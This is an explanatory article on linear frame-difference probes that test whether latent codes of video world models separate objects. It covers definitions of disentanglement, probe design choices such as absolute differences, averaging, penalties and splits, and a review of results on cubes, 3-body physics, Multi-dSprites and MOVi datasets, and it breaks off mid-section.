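# Linear probes of object identity in latent codes and what they show about disentanglement

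## Objects, latent codes and the question the test asks

Linear probing of object identity tests whether a neural network trained on images or video represents the objects in a scene separately. The method draws on two lines of research. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, fit small classifiers called probes to a network's internal activity to see what the probes can predict. Disentanglement researchers ask whether a network represents the independent factors of its input in independent parts of its internal code. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) gave the test its present form in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects* by adapting an older disentanglement measure to whole objects.

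### Five cubes on a table

Five cubes of different colours sit on a table in front of a fixed camera. Someone pushes the red cube a little to the left, and nothing else moves. Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, built a similar simulated scene, in which blocks on a grid can each move in four directions unless another block or the edge is in the way. An image of the scene has 50 by 50 pixels with three colour values each, or 7,500 numbers, but only the blocks' positions vary between images. A scene's factors of variation are the properties that can vary independently, such as a cube's position, size or colour.

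An encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the latent code, which is usually much shorter than the image's list of pixel values. The rest of the network works from this code to perform a task such as redrawing the image or predicting the next frame. In unsupervised training, nobody labels the cubes or marks which pixels belong to which cube, so any structure in the code has to come from the architecture, the training objective and the data.

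A frame pair is two images of one scene that differ in a single object. Each image is encoded as a latent code, and the difference vector is the absolute difference between the two codes at each coordinate. A linear classifier uses only this vector to predict which cube moved. For each cube, it computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and it picks the cube with the largest sum.

For example, suppose there are two cubes, one red and one blue, and a code with two coordinates. Pushing the red cube always gives a difference vector near (0.9, 0.2), and pushing the blue cube always gives one near (0.2, 0.9). The first coordinate minus the second is then about 0.7 for red and −0.7 for blue, so a threshold at zero correctly identifies which cube was pushed in every pair. Classes are linearly separable when a threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates can sort them correctly.

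A frame-difference probe is a linear classifier trained on difference vectors, and its score is its accuracy on held-out pairs. Random guessing among five equally common cubes would score 20 percent. A state probe instead takes the code of a single frame and predicts a property of the scene, such as the red cube's horizontal position.

### What counts as disentangled

The toy code gets a perfect score, even though both of its coordinates respond to both cubes. Whether it is disentangled depends on the definition, and researchers have never agreed on one.

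The strict definition of disentanglement gives each factor one coordinate. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the intuition that changing one underlying factor should change one factor of the learned code. If the five cubes can only slide on the table, the ideal code uses ten coordinates, two per cube.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) separates that ideal into modularity, compactness and explicitness. Modularity means that each factor affects its own part of the code, which no other factor affects. Compactness means that this part is as small as possible, ideally a single coordinate. Explicitness means that the full value of the factor can be recovered from the code. Of the three, compactness is the doubtful requirement, because if a single number stores the angle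 of a turning cube, the number jumps from 2π back to zero when the cube completes a turn, although the cube has barely moved. Two coordinates, the sine and cosine of the angle, avoid the jump.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) drops the compactness requirement. It defines a code as disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which responds to one kind of change in the world and stays fixed under all the others. A subspace is a set of directions within the code, and the simplest example is a block of coordinates. It may have any number of dimensions, so colour could take up one coordinate for hue or three for red, green and blue. The paper also shows that some factors cannot be separated even in principle. Rotations in three dimensions have to share a subspace, because turning an object about one axis and then another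 gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order.

Applied to objects, the looser definition gives each object its own subspace. For Saanum and colleagues, an object is disentangled from the others if changing it alters only one subspace and changing the others leaves that subspace unchanged. A cube's representation may then span many coordinates, and its position and colour may mix within its subspace. The exclusivity requirement is as strict as before. A code is entangled when one part of it responds to several factors or several objects.

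Disentanglement can mean that objects are encoded in separate neurons or only in separate subspaces. Saanum and colleagues explain their definition as objects having completely non-overlapping populations of neurons, which means separate coordinates. Higgins and colleagues do not tie subspaces to the coordinate axes. Suppose that in the toy code red pushes always shift the code along one fixed direction and blue pushes along another, and that both directions involve the same neurons. The code is then disentangled by the subspace definition but not by the neuron definition. Anyone who claims disentanglement ought to state which definition they mean.

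Training on images alone does not guarantee either kind. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways, with every factor mixed into every other, without changing the distribution of images. The images therefore provide no basis for preferring the unscrambled code. That preference has to come from assumptions in the model and the data, and we have to measure whether those assumptions worked.

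### Slot models and distributed models

One such assumption is that the latent code should have a separate block, called a slot, for each object. The best-known slot model comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. Their network extracts features from all over the image, sets a handful of slot vectors to random values and then updates them over several rounds (three in their experiments). In each round the network divides each feature's weight among the slots in shares that add up to one, so a feature that counts heavily towards one slot counts little towards the rest. Each slot gradually tends to gather the features of one object. A decoder then draws each slot separately, as a small picture and a mask that marks its place in the image, and combines the results.

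Kipf and colleagues get their slots more directly. The last layer of their image network has one feature map per object, which they treat as that object's mask, and a small shared network turns each map into that object's part of the code. A distributed model has one undivided latent code, in which any coordinate may carry information about any cube.

Researchers evaluate slot models by comparing their masks with the true outlines of the objects, usually with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of pixels agree after correcting for chance. Slot Attention scored 98.8 percent on simple rendered scenes of up to six objects, while a version with an ordinary network in place of the attention module scored 60.4 percent. A distributed model has no masks, so the index is undefined for it. The more formal measure in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady,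 Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) checks whether each true object corresponds to exactly one inferred slot through an invertible function, so it can't be applied to a model without slots either.

The frame-difference probe requires less of the model. It needs an encoder and frame pairs with known answers, which a simulator can easily provide, but no slots or decoder. It can therefore compare models with slots and models with undivided codes on one scale, which could inform the current dispute over whether slots are better. The Slot Attention paper opens by criticizing most deep learning for producing distributed codes that miss the compositional structure of natural scenes. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) found that slots helped most when data, variety or computing power was limited, while undivided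 codes matched or outperformed them on easier problems with plenty of all three.

Slot models need testing too, because their design doesn't guarantee one object per slot. Training may still put two cubes in one slot or split one cube between two. Brady and colleagues proved that slots recover the true objects under certain conditions, chiefly that the encoder loses no information and that no pixel in the decoded image depends on more than one slot. They also found that existing slot models generally recovered objects better the more closely they met those conditions.

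### Why the classifier is linear

Any classifier can serve as a probe, and a large neural network would often score higher than a linear one, but researchers deliberately choose a weak one. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare the linear probe to a thermometer because it has its own trainable parameters and measures the network without changing it. Their argument starts from the fact that a layer cannot add information about its input and can only preserve or lose what it receives. A photograph of a lion printed as raw bytes contains the same information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion in time to escape only from the picture. Training similarly puts information into a form that is easier to use. A linear classifier measures this ease of use because it can only compute weighted sums of the values in the code.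 A stronger classifier could transform the code into a more usable form itself, so a high score would partly reflect the probe.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports their argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a code holds. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But the amount is less interesting for the cubes, because the pixels already show which cube moved, and so will nearly any code that retains information about the cubes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still advises using simple probes where possible and comparing against random representations.

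The untrained baseline is the same probe applied to the same architecture with random weights. This comparison is necessary because random weights alone can partly separate the classes. In a small digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that a probe's error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across untrained layers.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

A high score on the cubes invites several conclusions, and people often run them together:

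1. The objects can be read from the code.
2. The objects occupy separate parts of the code.
3. The codes of the objects combine correctly in new scenes.
4. The model uses the object information.

The frame-difference probe tests the first claim directly and the others only indirectly. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the following sections cover them in this order.

Pretrained vision encoders show that an object's identity can be readable even when objects are not represented separately. Many of these encoders cut an image into patches and give each patch a vector called a token. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, used photographs that contain, for instance, a cat or a dog together with a chair or a couch. They trained linear probes on the tokens that lie on the chair or couch, first to identify the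 furniture and then to identify the animal. They balanced the combinations so that a probe could not infer the animal from the furniture. Probes on one object's tokens identified the other object far more often than expected by chance.

Overlap of this sort may even be efficient, because a network can code more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can recover the factors of a scene from a wide enough random network even though those factors account for little of the variation in the network's code.

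Testing whether object codes combine requires scenes that were not in the training data. Kapl and colleagues illustrate compositional generalization with a model that has seen only red cubes and blue spheres but should still handle a blue cube. In the block scenes, the new combinations are new arrangements of the blocks. Kipf and colleagues put the number of possible states at about 6.4 million and trained on 1,000 runs of 100 steps, so the training data covered less than 2 percent of them. Additive structure would help with such combinations. A scene's code is additive if it is the sum of one vector per part and each vector stays the same whatever the other parts are.

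Readable, separate objects are not enough by themselves for a model to handle new combinations. Kapl and colleagues trained one question-answering network on the true properties of every visible object instead of an image code. It answered questions about familiar combinations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when training had covered fewer combinations. Separate object codes are not always necessary either, since Saanum and colleagues report distributed models that predict new arrangements well although their object codes overlap.

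Probes are least able to support the claim that the model uses the information. Researchers fit a probe after the model has finished training, and they don't use the model's output to fit it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained language models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the models' codes. Information about the red cube might likewise be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Testing this requires removing or swapping that information in the code and checking whether the model's prediction for the red cube changes.

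## Making the frame pairs and training the classifier

Saanum and colleagues run the frame-difference probe in seven steps:

1. Train the encoder on ordinary videos and then freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Render pairs of images from the same kind of scene. Change one object between the two images and leave everything else alone.
3. Label each pair with the object that changed.
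4. Encode both images.
5. Subtract one code from the other and take the absolute value at each coordinate.
6. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the difference vector. Include an L1 penalty, which is a cost proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights.
7. Report the classifier's accuracy on held-out pairs.

If e is the encoder and x and x′ are the two images, the difference vector is

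d = |e(x) − e(x′)|

Suppose someone pushes the red cube and the three-coordinate code changes from (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) to (0.9, −1.1, 0.5). The absolute differences between the coordinates give d = (0.7, 0.1, 0), and the label is "red".

The classifier's score for object k is s_k = w_k · d + b_k, where w_k is the list of weights for that object and b_k is a constant called the intercept. Suppose there are only two cubes, the weights are (1, −1, 0) for red and (−1, 1, 0) for blue, and both intercepts are zero. Red then scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and blue scores −0.6, so the classifier correctly picks red.

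Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(s_k) by the sum of the exponentials for all objects. Here red gets a probability of 0.77. Training then minimizes

average of −log p(correct object) + λ × (sum of absolute weights)

This pair contributes 0.26 to the average, and the four non-zero weights add a penalty of 4λ. A larger λ sets more weights to exactly zero. Saanum and colleagues report neither λ nor the number of pairs, so anyone who repeats the test has to choose both.

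### From factors to objects

For *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues generated 737,280 black-and-white images of a heart, an oval or a square in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. To make a frame pair, they drew a shape and a starting value for each of the four factors, then picked one factor and a direction at random and moved that factor to a new value in that direction. They trained the classifier to identify which of the four factors had changed. They divided each difference vector by its largest coordinate, so (0.7, 0.1, 0) would become (1, 0.14, 0).

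A year later, the same group reversed this setup in *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017). They kept one factor the same within each pair and drew all the others independently for each image. If the fixed factor is size, the two shapes have the same size but unrelated positions and rotations. The classifier predicts which factor stayed the same, based on which coordinates changed little. Another factor may also happen to change little in any one pair, so the group averaged the difference vectors of many pairs with the same fixed factor. They no longer divided by the largest coordinate.

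The 2017 version became the standard one. In the implementation by Locatello and colleagues, each input to the classifier is an average over 64 pairs. They train a logistic regression, using the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, on 10,000 of these averages and test it on another 5,000, so one run uses 960,000 pairs.

Saanum and colleagues cite the 2017 paper as the basis for their test, but the test is closer to the 2016 one because they use single pairs and ask what changed. Unlike the 2016 test, theirs is about objects rather than factors.

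| Version | Within a pair | The classifier predicts | Input | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues, 2016 | One factor changes | The changed factor | One difference vector, divided by its largest coordinate | Linear, no penalty described |
| Higgins and colleagues, 2017 | One factor stays the same | The fixed factor | Average of many difference vectors | Linear, no penalty described |
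| Locatello and colleagues, 2020 | One factor stays the same | The fixed factor | Average of 64 difference vectors | Logistic regression, default settings |
| Saanum and colleagues, 2024 | One object changes | The changed object | One difference vector | Linear, L1 penalty |

*β-VAE Reproducibility* (Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues, 2021) cites Kim and Mnih's finding that the classifier in the 2017 version can reach 100 percent accuracy even when only all but one of the factors are disentangled. It can identify the remaining factor by elimination, because if none of the other factors stayed the same, that one must have. Kim and Mnih's own measure avoids this by finding the coordinate that varies least while a factor is fixed, then assigning each coordinate to a factor by majority vote.

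The classifier can also identify objects by elimination in the object version. Suppose an encoder ignores the blue cube. Pushing the red cube gives a difference vector of (0.7, 0), and pushing the blue cube gives (0, 0). A threshold of 0.35 on the first coordinate sorts every pair correctly, although the code contains no information about the blue cube. One easy check is to report the average size of the difference vector for each object, which would be zero for blue. Another is to refit the classifier without intercepts, because a zero vector then gives every object the same score.

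### Signed or absolute differences

Dropping the minus signs loses little, because a linear classifier can barely use signed differences. Suppose the red cube moves left as often as right, and the two moves change the code by opposite amounts, v and −v. A classifier without intercepts has its boundary through the origin, so v and −v fall on opposite sides and it gets one right and the other wrong. If the blue cube behaves the same way, accuracy is 50 percent however clearly the code distinguishes the two cubes. More objects don't help, because the object with the highest score for v has the lowest score for −v, so the classifier is right at most half the time.

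Intercepts help only in part. The signed differences average to zero for each cube. A linear boundary therefore can't put all the red pairs on one side and all the blue pairs on the other, because it would also have to separate their identical averages. This holds however the cubes move, since shuffling the order of the two frames in each pair produces the same symmetry.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows how much the absolute value can matter on a different task. Ghorbani used 360 simulated videos from the IntPhys benchmark, in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanish. A linear classifier used a video generator's latent codes, summarized on a four-by-four grid, and had to score the possible version of a scene higher than the impossible one. With signed frame-to-frame changes added to the grid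 values, it succeeded on 52.2 percent of the comparisons, near the 50 percent expected by chance. With absolute changes added instead, it succeeded on 79.6 percent, and with absolute changes alone, it succeeded on 77.9 percent.

Ghorbani explains that a signed change is a weighted sum of the values in the two codes. A linear classifier that has both codes can already compute it, so supplying it adds nothing. The absolute value of the change is not a weighted sum, so supplying it gives the classifier information it could not otherwise extract.

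In the object test, "linearly separable" describes the difference vectors, not the codes. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear state probe could recover any information about the red cube from a single frame. Taking the absolute value also discards whether two coordinates changed in the same direction or in opposite directions, which makes the score depend on the axes of the code.

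### Single pairs or averages

Averaging removes noise, but it can also make a heavily entangled code look disentangled. Suppose a coordinate changes by 2.1 on average when the red cube moves and by 2.0 when the blue cube moves, and individual changes are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.4. On single pairs, the best threshold, 2.05, identifies which cube moved 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. With the same encoder, averaging 64 pairs cuts the standard deviation to 0.05 and raises the accuracy to 84 percent, and averaging 256 pairs raises it to 98 percent.

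Fil and colleagues saw this effect in real models. They varied the number of pairs per average from 16 to 256 in the 2017 version of the test. Averaging over more pairs raised the scores, most clearly for two older linear methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. It also brought the neural networks' scores closer together, which made it harder to tell the better networks from the worse ones.

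Some averaging is hard to avoid in the 2017 version, because all the factors but one change at random in every pair. The object version doesn't need it, since only one object changes. Single pairs also fit the claim better, because they test whether one change is enough to identify the object. A large average mainly tests whether the objects' typical difference vectors differ at all. Scores from single pairs should never be compared with scores from averages.

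### Normalization and the penalty

Coordinates often differ in scale. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* deals with this in a related test, which measures how far camera movement between two frames changes a latent code. <br>

That 2026 paper divides each coordinate by its standard deviation on the training data, because the codes of different models have different scales.

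Scale matters more once the classifier has an L1 penalty. If one coordinate is a hundred times smaller than another but equally informative, it needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect. That weight incurs a hundred times the penalty, so the classifier will tend to give the smaller coordinate a weight of zero. Scale also affects comparisons between models. Saanum and colleagues trained their contrastive models to push the codes of different frames apart up to a squared distance of 1 on the simpler datasets and 100 on the realistic ones, so the same λ may affect the two groups of models differently.

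Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this problem, but it can also scale up the noise in a coordinate that hardly responds to anything until that noise is as large as the signal in other coordinates. Locatello and colleagues avoid this in their implementation of Kim and Mnih's measure by excluding coordinates whose variance is below 0.05. The standard deviations should come from the training pairs only, since otherwise information about the test pairs leaks into the classifier.

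The 2016 method divides each difference vector by its own largest coordinate. This removes the overall size of the change, so the classifier can't identify a cube merely because it tends to move further. But it also scales tiny, noisy differences up to full size, and it is undefined when the two codes are identical.

Saanum and colleagues attribute the L1 penalty to Higgins and colleagues, but neither the 2016 nor the 2017 paper describes one. Some penalty is still useful because the codes in the realistic datasets have 500 coordinates, so a classifier for five cubes has 2,500 weights and could overfit a small training set. The L1 penalty limits this by making the classifier use few coordinates. However, it can make a code score too low if the code spreads information about each object over many coordinates. When several coordinates carry the same information, it may also keep one and drop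 the rest more or less arbitrarily, so the remaining weights don't reliably show where an object is represented. The default penalty in scikit-learn, which applies to the squares of the weights, shrinks them without setting them to zero.

Fil and colleagues found that the choice of classifier made little difference. On the simple shapes, two linear classifiers, a small neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) averaged between 77.6 and 80.7 percent, while each classifier's scores had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points. However, their codes had only ten coordinates and their inputs were averages. The penalty may well matter more with 500 coordinates and single pairs, so it is worth trying both kinds of penalty and choosing λ by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest).

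### What should change, and by how much

A larger change is usually easier to detect. In the 2016 version a factor could jump to any value in the chosen direction, while Saanum and colleagues compare successive frames, so the two designs can give quite different scores for the same encoder. If one object typically moves further than the others, the classifier can use the distance to identify it, so every object should have the same distribution of change sizes. Reporting accuracy separately for small, medium and large changes shows whether the score depends on a few big jumps.

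Some pairs show no visible change. In the block scenes of Kipf and colleagues, a blocked push leaves the two images identical, so a label based on the attempted push is meaningless. In three-dimensional scenes, a cube can also move while hidden behind another. It is best to discard such pairs and report how many there were.

The opposite problem is that changing one object in the simulator can also change the pixels of others. Moving a cube in a rendered scene also moves its shadow, and may hide or reveal part of a neighbouring object. Spacing objects well apart and using soft lighting reduces this, and comparing isolated with crowded scenes shows how much it matters.

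Artificial pairs can also look unlike anything in the training videos. In one dataset that Saanum and colleagues use, three bodies influence each other's motion, and the encoder takes two stacked frames so that it can infer velocity. In the evaluation videos, one body changes while the others stay fixed, which doesn't happen under the original physics. A low score on this dataset may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

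Finally, the tester has to decide how many properties may change within a pair. If only position changes, the score applies only to position, and an encoder might separate the cubes' positions but mix up their colours. If position, size and rotation all change at once, the classifier has more information, but the tester can't tell which properties it used. Changing one property per pair, and choosing different properties for different pairs, is more informative because it allows a separate score for each property.

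Each object should undergo each type of change equally often. Saanum and colleagues compared the difference vectors of 300 pairs and found that the vectors grouped by action, such as rotating or shrinking, as well as by object. If the heart mostly rotated and the square mostly shrank, a classifier could score well by recognizing the action.

### Splitting the pairs

Splitting the pairs randomly into training and test sets is simple but makes the test too easy. The most obvious leak comes from reversed pairs. Swapping the two frames does not change the absolute difference, so if a pair is in the training set and its reverse is in the test set, the classifier is tested on a vector it was trained on. Successive pairs from one video are nearly as bad, since they share a frame and most of the scene.

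The block scenes have a less obvious leak. Five blocks move on a grid of 25 cells, which has 40 pairs of neighbouring cells. Ignoring direction, each block has 40 possible moves, so the five blocks have 200 in total. A few thousand random training pairs will include nearly all of them. The test pairs therefore contain moves the classifier saw in training, with the other four blocks in new places. A high score shows that the classifier can recognize a familiar move in a new arrangement, but it is little evidence that the classifier can recognize a new move.

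A stricter split separates three things:

- **Scenes.** All pairs from one video, or with one arrangement of the unchanged objects, go on the same side. Ghorbani does this with the four versions of each IntPhys scenario, and he also chooses the penalty using only the training scenarios.
- **Positions.** The changed object occupies different places in training and testing. On the grid, the training moves could stay within the left three columns and the test moves within the right two. That leaves 22 training moves and 13 test moves per block, and excludes the five that cross the line.
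- **Types of change.** The classifier trains on some kinds of change and takes its test on others.

Splitting an existing dataset by scene, position and type of change at once leaves most of it unused. If 80 percent of scenes, 80 percent of positions and three of the four types of change go to training, only 48 percent of the pairs can be used for training and 1 percent for testing. With a simulator, it is easier to generate the two sets separately.

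Holding out types of change can make a perfectly disentangled code fail the test. Under the strict definition of disentanglement, the ideal code has one coordinate for each cube's horizontal position and another for its vertical position. If all the training pairs show horizontal moves, the vertical coordinates never change, so the classifier learns nothing about them and performs at chance on vertical moves. A fairer test trains on horizontal and vertical moves and holds out diagonal ones, which are new but involve only coordinates that changed in training.

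It therefore makes sense to report accuracy separately for the random split and each stricter split. If accuracy falls only when positions are new, for instance, the encoder may represent the red cube differently on the left and right of the table.

The standard implementation doesn't keep training and test images separate. From the 737,280 images of simple shapes, it draws 1.28 million times for training and 640,000 times for testing, so about four in five test images also appear in training. This probably does little harm with ten coordinates and heavy averaging, but a classifier with 2,500 weights trained on single pairs can memorize more easily.

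The encoder's training data can also be split. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues trained a model on about 55 percent of the combinations of shape, size, position and rotation. The training data included squares and small shapes, but no small squares. The researchers then ran the test only on the missing combinations. This split tests whether the encoder generalizes to new combinations, whereas the splits above test whether the classifier does.

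Higgins and colleagues trained each model ten times, ran the classifier three times on each, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude failed runs. This raises the reported figure. When Fil and colleagues kept every run of the best-known model, its mean was 89.1 percent and its median 95.2 percent, compared with 99.2 percent in the 2017 paper. It is better to report results from every trained encoder, because frequent failure to separate objects is also a finding.

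### When "object 3" has no fixed meaning

Objects are easy to label when every video contains the same five cubes, but harder to label in MOVi-A, one of the datasets that Saanum and colleagues use. The number, shapes and physical properties of its objects vary between videos, so "object 3" may be a sphere in one video and a cube in the next. Saanum and colleagues do not explain how they labelled these objects, which makes the MOVi-A score difficult to interpret.

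Using the simulator's numbering is the worst option. The numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the code to reflect them, and they also distort the chance level. Suppose a scene has three to ten objects, each count equally often, and the changed object is chosen at random. Object 1 exists in every scene, but object 10 exists in only one scene in eight. Always answering "object 1" is then right 18 percent of the time, not the 10 percent expected from ten equally likely labels.

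The cleanest solution is to keep the varied videos for training the encoder but use a fixed set of objects for the test. The tester picks a set, such as a red cube, a blue sphere and a green cylinder, renders many pairs with just these objects, and fits a classifier. Repeating this with many other sets, each with its own classifier, gives an average score and shows how much the score varies between sets. Every set should have the same number of objects so that the chance level stays the same.

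Labelling by a visible property, such as colour or shape, allows a single classifier for all videos, but it no longer tests whether the code distinguishes individual objects. A classifier that recognizes "a cube changed" can't tell two cubes apart, and it may succeed even if the code mixes them completely. Labelling by place, such as "the leftmost object", tests whether the code shows where something changed rather than which object changed. The label also passes to another object whenever two objects swap places.

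The choice of classes can matter even when every label is clear. Higgins and colleagues left shape out of their list of factors in 2017. When Fil and colleagues added it as a fifth class, the same model's mean score fell from 89.1 to 74.5 percent, while chance level fell only from 25 to 20 percent. Leaving a small or often hidden object out of an object test could raise the score in the same way, so the test should include every object in the scene and report accuracy for each.

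If a fixed set of objects is impossible, the tester can use two frame pairs from the same scene and have the classifier predict whether the same object changed in both, without naming the object. The input could be the absolute difference between the two difference vectors. Chance accuracy is 50 percent when there are equal numbers of "same" and "different" cases. The two pairs should show different moves, because otherwise the classifier could succeed by matching the moves instead of the objects.

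## Scores for models trained on videos of objects

Saanum and colleagues tested whether a distributed model can learn to separate objects without slots. They trained distributed models and slot models on the same unlabelled videos, varied the training objective and the amount of data, and ran the frame-difference probe. With the most data, distributed models that predicted the next frame's code scored close to 100 percent on two simple datasets and around 70 percent on three harder ones. A version that was not trained to predict future frames scored close to chance.

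| Dataset | Objects | Actions supplied | Coordinates in the code | Training runs per model | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | Five cubes on a grid | Yes | 50 | 5 | 20% |
| 3-body physics | Three bodies that influence each other's motion | No | 50 | 5 | 33% |
| Multi-dSprites | Four flat shapes | Yes | 50 | 5 | 25% |
| MOVi (simple) | The same five cubes in every video | No | 500 | 3 | 20% |
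| MOVi-A | Up to ten objects, different in each video | No | 500 | 3 | Unclear |

The chance levels assume that each object changes equally often. The first two datasets come from Kipf and colleagues. Saanum and colleagues made Multi-dSprites, which shows four shapes of different colours that drift at random in position, size and rotation. Both MOVi datasets come from Kubric, a simulator that renders realistic three-dimensional scenes. The simple one has 14,000 videos in which only the cubes' starting positions and speeds vary, and MOVi-A has almost 10,000 videos.

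Fifty coordinates are more than are needed to describe the simple scenes. Ten are enough for the cubes, and sixteen cover the position, size and rotation of four sprites. If objects share coordinates in these codes, it isn't because there are too few coordinates.

### Four ways to train the encoder

The four distributed models all use a convolutional encoder, which scans an image with small filters, followed by a small fully connected network. They differ in what they learn to do with the code.

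The auto-encoder reconstructs the frame it encodes. The sequential auto-encoder adds a dynamics module, a network that predicts the next frame's code from the current frame's code. The model then reconstructs the next frame from the predicted code, and it also learns to bring that code close to the one the encoder produces from the next frame itself.

The two contrastive models draw nothing. The static one learns to give a frame and an altered copy of it similar codes, and to keep the frame's code away from those of other frames. The contrastive world model uses the next frame in place of an altered copy. It minimizes

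‖z′ − p‖² + max(0, m − ‖z⁻ − p‖²)

Here p is the predicted code of the next frame, z′ is that frame's actual code, z⁻ is the code of an unrelated frame, and m is a fixed margin. The encoder could make the first term zero by giving every frame the same code. The second term prevents this by adding a penalty whenever the unrelated frame's code lies within a squared distance m of the prediction.

On cubes and Multi-dSprites, the dynamics module also receives the action. Where one frame doesn't contain enough information to predict the next, a small transformer combines several past frames.

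The auto-encoders are compared with Slot Attention, and the contrastive world model is compared with the structured model of Kipf and colleagues, which is trained with the same loss. On MOVi, these slot models had one slot for the background and one for each possible object, for a total of six slots on the simple version and eleven on MOVi-A.

The contrastive world model predicted about as well as or better than its slot counterpart on all five datasets. Each model predicted ten steps ahead, or three on MOVi, without seeing any new frames. A prediction counted as correct if the true final frame had the closest code among 1,000 candidates. Frames were compared using each model's own codes, so a model could succeed while ignoring details that don't help distinguish the candidates.

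### What next-state prediction adds

Saanum and colleagues plot the probe's scores and give only round figures in the text. The contrastive world model scored close to 100 percent on cubes and 3-body physics. The 3-body result is more surprising because its frame pairs are so unlike the training videos. On Multi-dSprites and the MOVi datasets, the model scored around 70 percent. With four equally likely sprites, chance is 25 percent, so a score of 70 percent is 60 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score. Untrained encoders scored only slightly above chance.

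Scores rose with the number of training videos. Saanum and colleagues take this as a hint that separable objects could emerge with scale even in complex scenes. But they trained every model for a fixed number of passes through its data (100, or 125 on MOVi), so a model with ten times as many videos also had about ten times as many weight updates. Training the small-data models for longer would show how much of the rise comes from the extra videos rather than the extra updates.

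The static contrastive model was trained on the same frames and scored close to chance, which is the main evidence that next-state prediction matters. A plausible reason is that predicting what a push does to the red cube requires the cube's position in a form that the dynamics module can update wherever the other cubes are. The contrastive model only has to tell two frames apart, which it can do using any distinctive feature.

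The comparison is flawed because the static model also trains on altered copies. Saanum and colleagues don't specify the alterations, but both papers they cite for the technique crop images at random, which shifts everything in the picture. If they did the same, the static model learned to disregard small shifts, which the probe then tested. This may explain only part of the low score, because a crop moves all the objects together, while only one object moves between paired frames. Altering only colour or adding noise would make the comparison fairer.

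Actions may also contribute to the high scores. In the cubes simulator, an action specifies one cube and one direction, so during training the dynamics module receives almost exactly the information the probe later has to recover. Actions can't fully explain the scores, because 3-body physics has no actions and its scores were just as high. Training the same model on cubes with and without actions would show how much they contribute.

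The auto-encoders provide cleaner evidence because neither uses altered copies. Objects were clearly more separable in the sequential auto-encoder than in the static one. The sequential model's score rose steadily with more data on four of the five datasets, while the static model's did so only on Multi-dSprites. On cubes and 3-body physics, the auto-encoders generally scored lower than the contrastive world model.

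Prediction isn't sufficient on its own. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model from scratch only to predict the next code, and its codes nearly collapsed to a constant. Saanum and colleagues always paired prediction with either the contrastive term or the redrawing of frames, both of which prevent this collapse.

A model that has already trained on video may not benefit from further next-state prediction either. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned V-JEPA 2, a large video model, in several ways and then measured how well a small neural network could recover a robot arm's actions from its codes. Before fine-tuning, the probe's R², the share of variation it explains, was 0.46. Fine-tuning the model to infer the action from two successive frames raised it to 0.86, but fine-tuning it to predict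 the next code from the current code and the action lowered it to 0.33. Because these probes recovered actions, the result doesn't contradict the finding that next-state prediction separates objects, but it suggests that the finding may apply only to particular training setups.

### Better pictures from less separable codes

On MOVi, the static auto-encoder reconstructed new arrangements of objects more accurately than the sequential one, although objects were substantially less separable in its latent codes. Slot Attention reconstructed them slightly more accurately than both. Saanum and colleagues measured accuracy with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activity they produce in a pretrained vision network.

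Comparing reconstructed images somewhat favours the static model, because it was trained to reconstruct the current frame, while the sequential model's decoder learned to draw from predicted codes. Even so, picture quality clearly can't replace the linear probe as a test of object identity. A decoder is nonlinear, so it can use information that a linear classifier can't extract. A code may therefore contain everything about five cubes and still get a low probe score.

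Newer video models show a similar gap. Yeom and colleagues found that the models with the most accurate pixels, including two auto-encoders built purely for reconstruction, had R² values of zero or less for actions, so always guessing the average action would have done as well or better. V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict missing parts of a video's code instead of its pixels, reached 0.84 after fine-tuning on actions, though its picture quality was only moderate.

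### Sorting the changes by object and by action

Saanum and colleagues measured how much objects overlap in the code, which a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. They took 300 frame pairs from cubes and Multi-dSprites and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of difference vectors. For vectors without negative entries, the similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if no coordinate is active in both.

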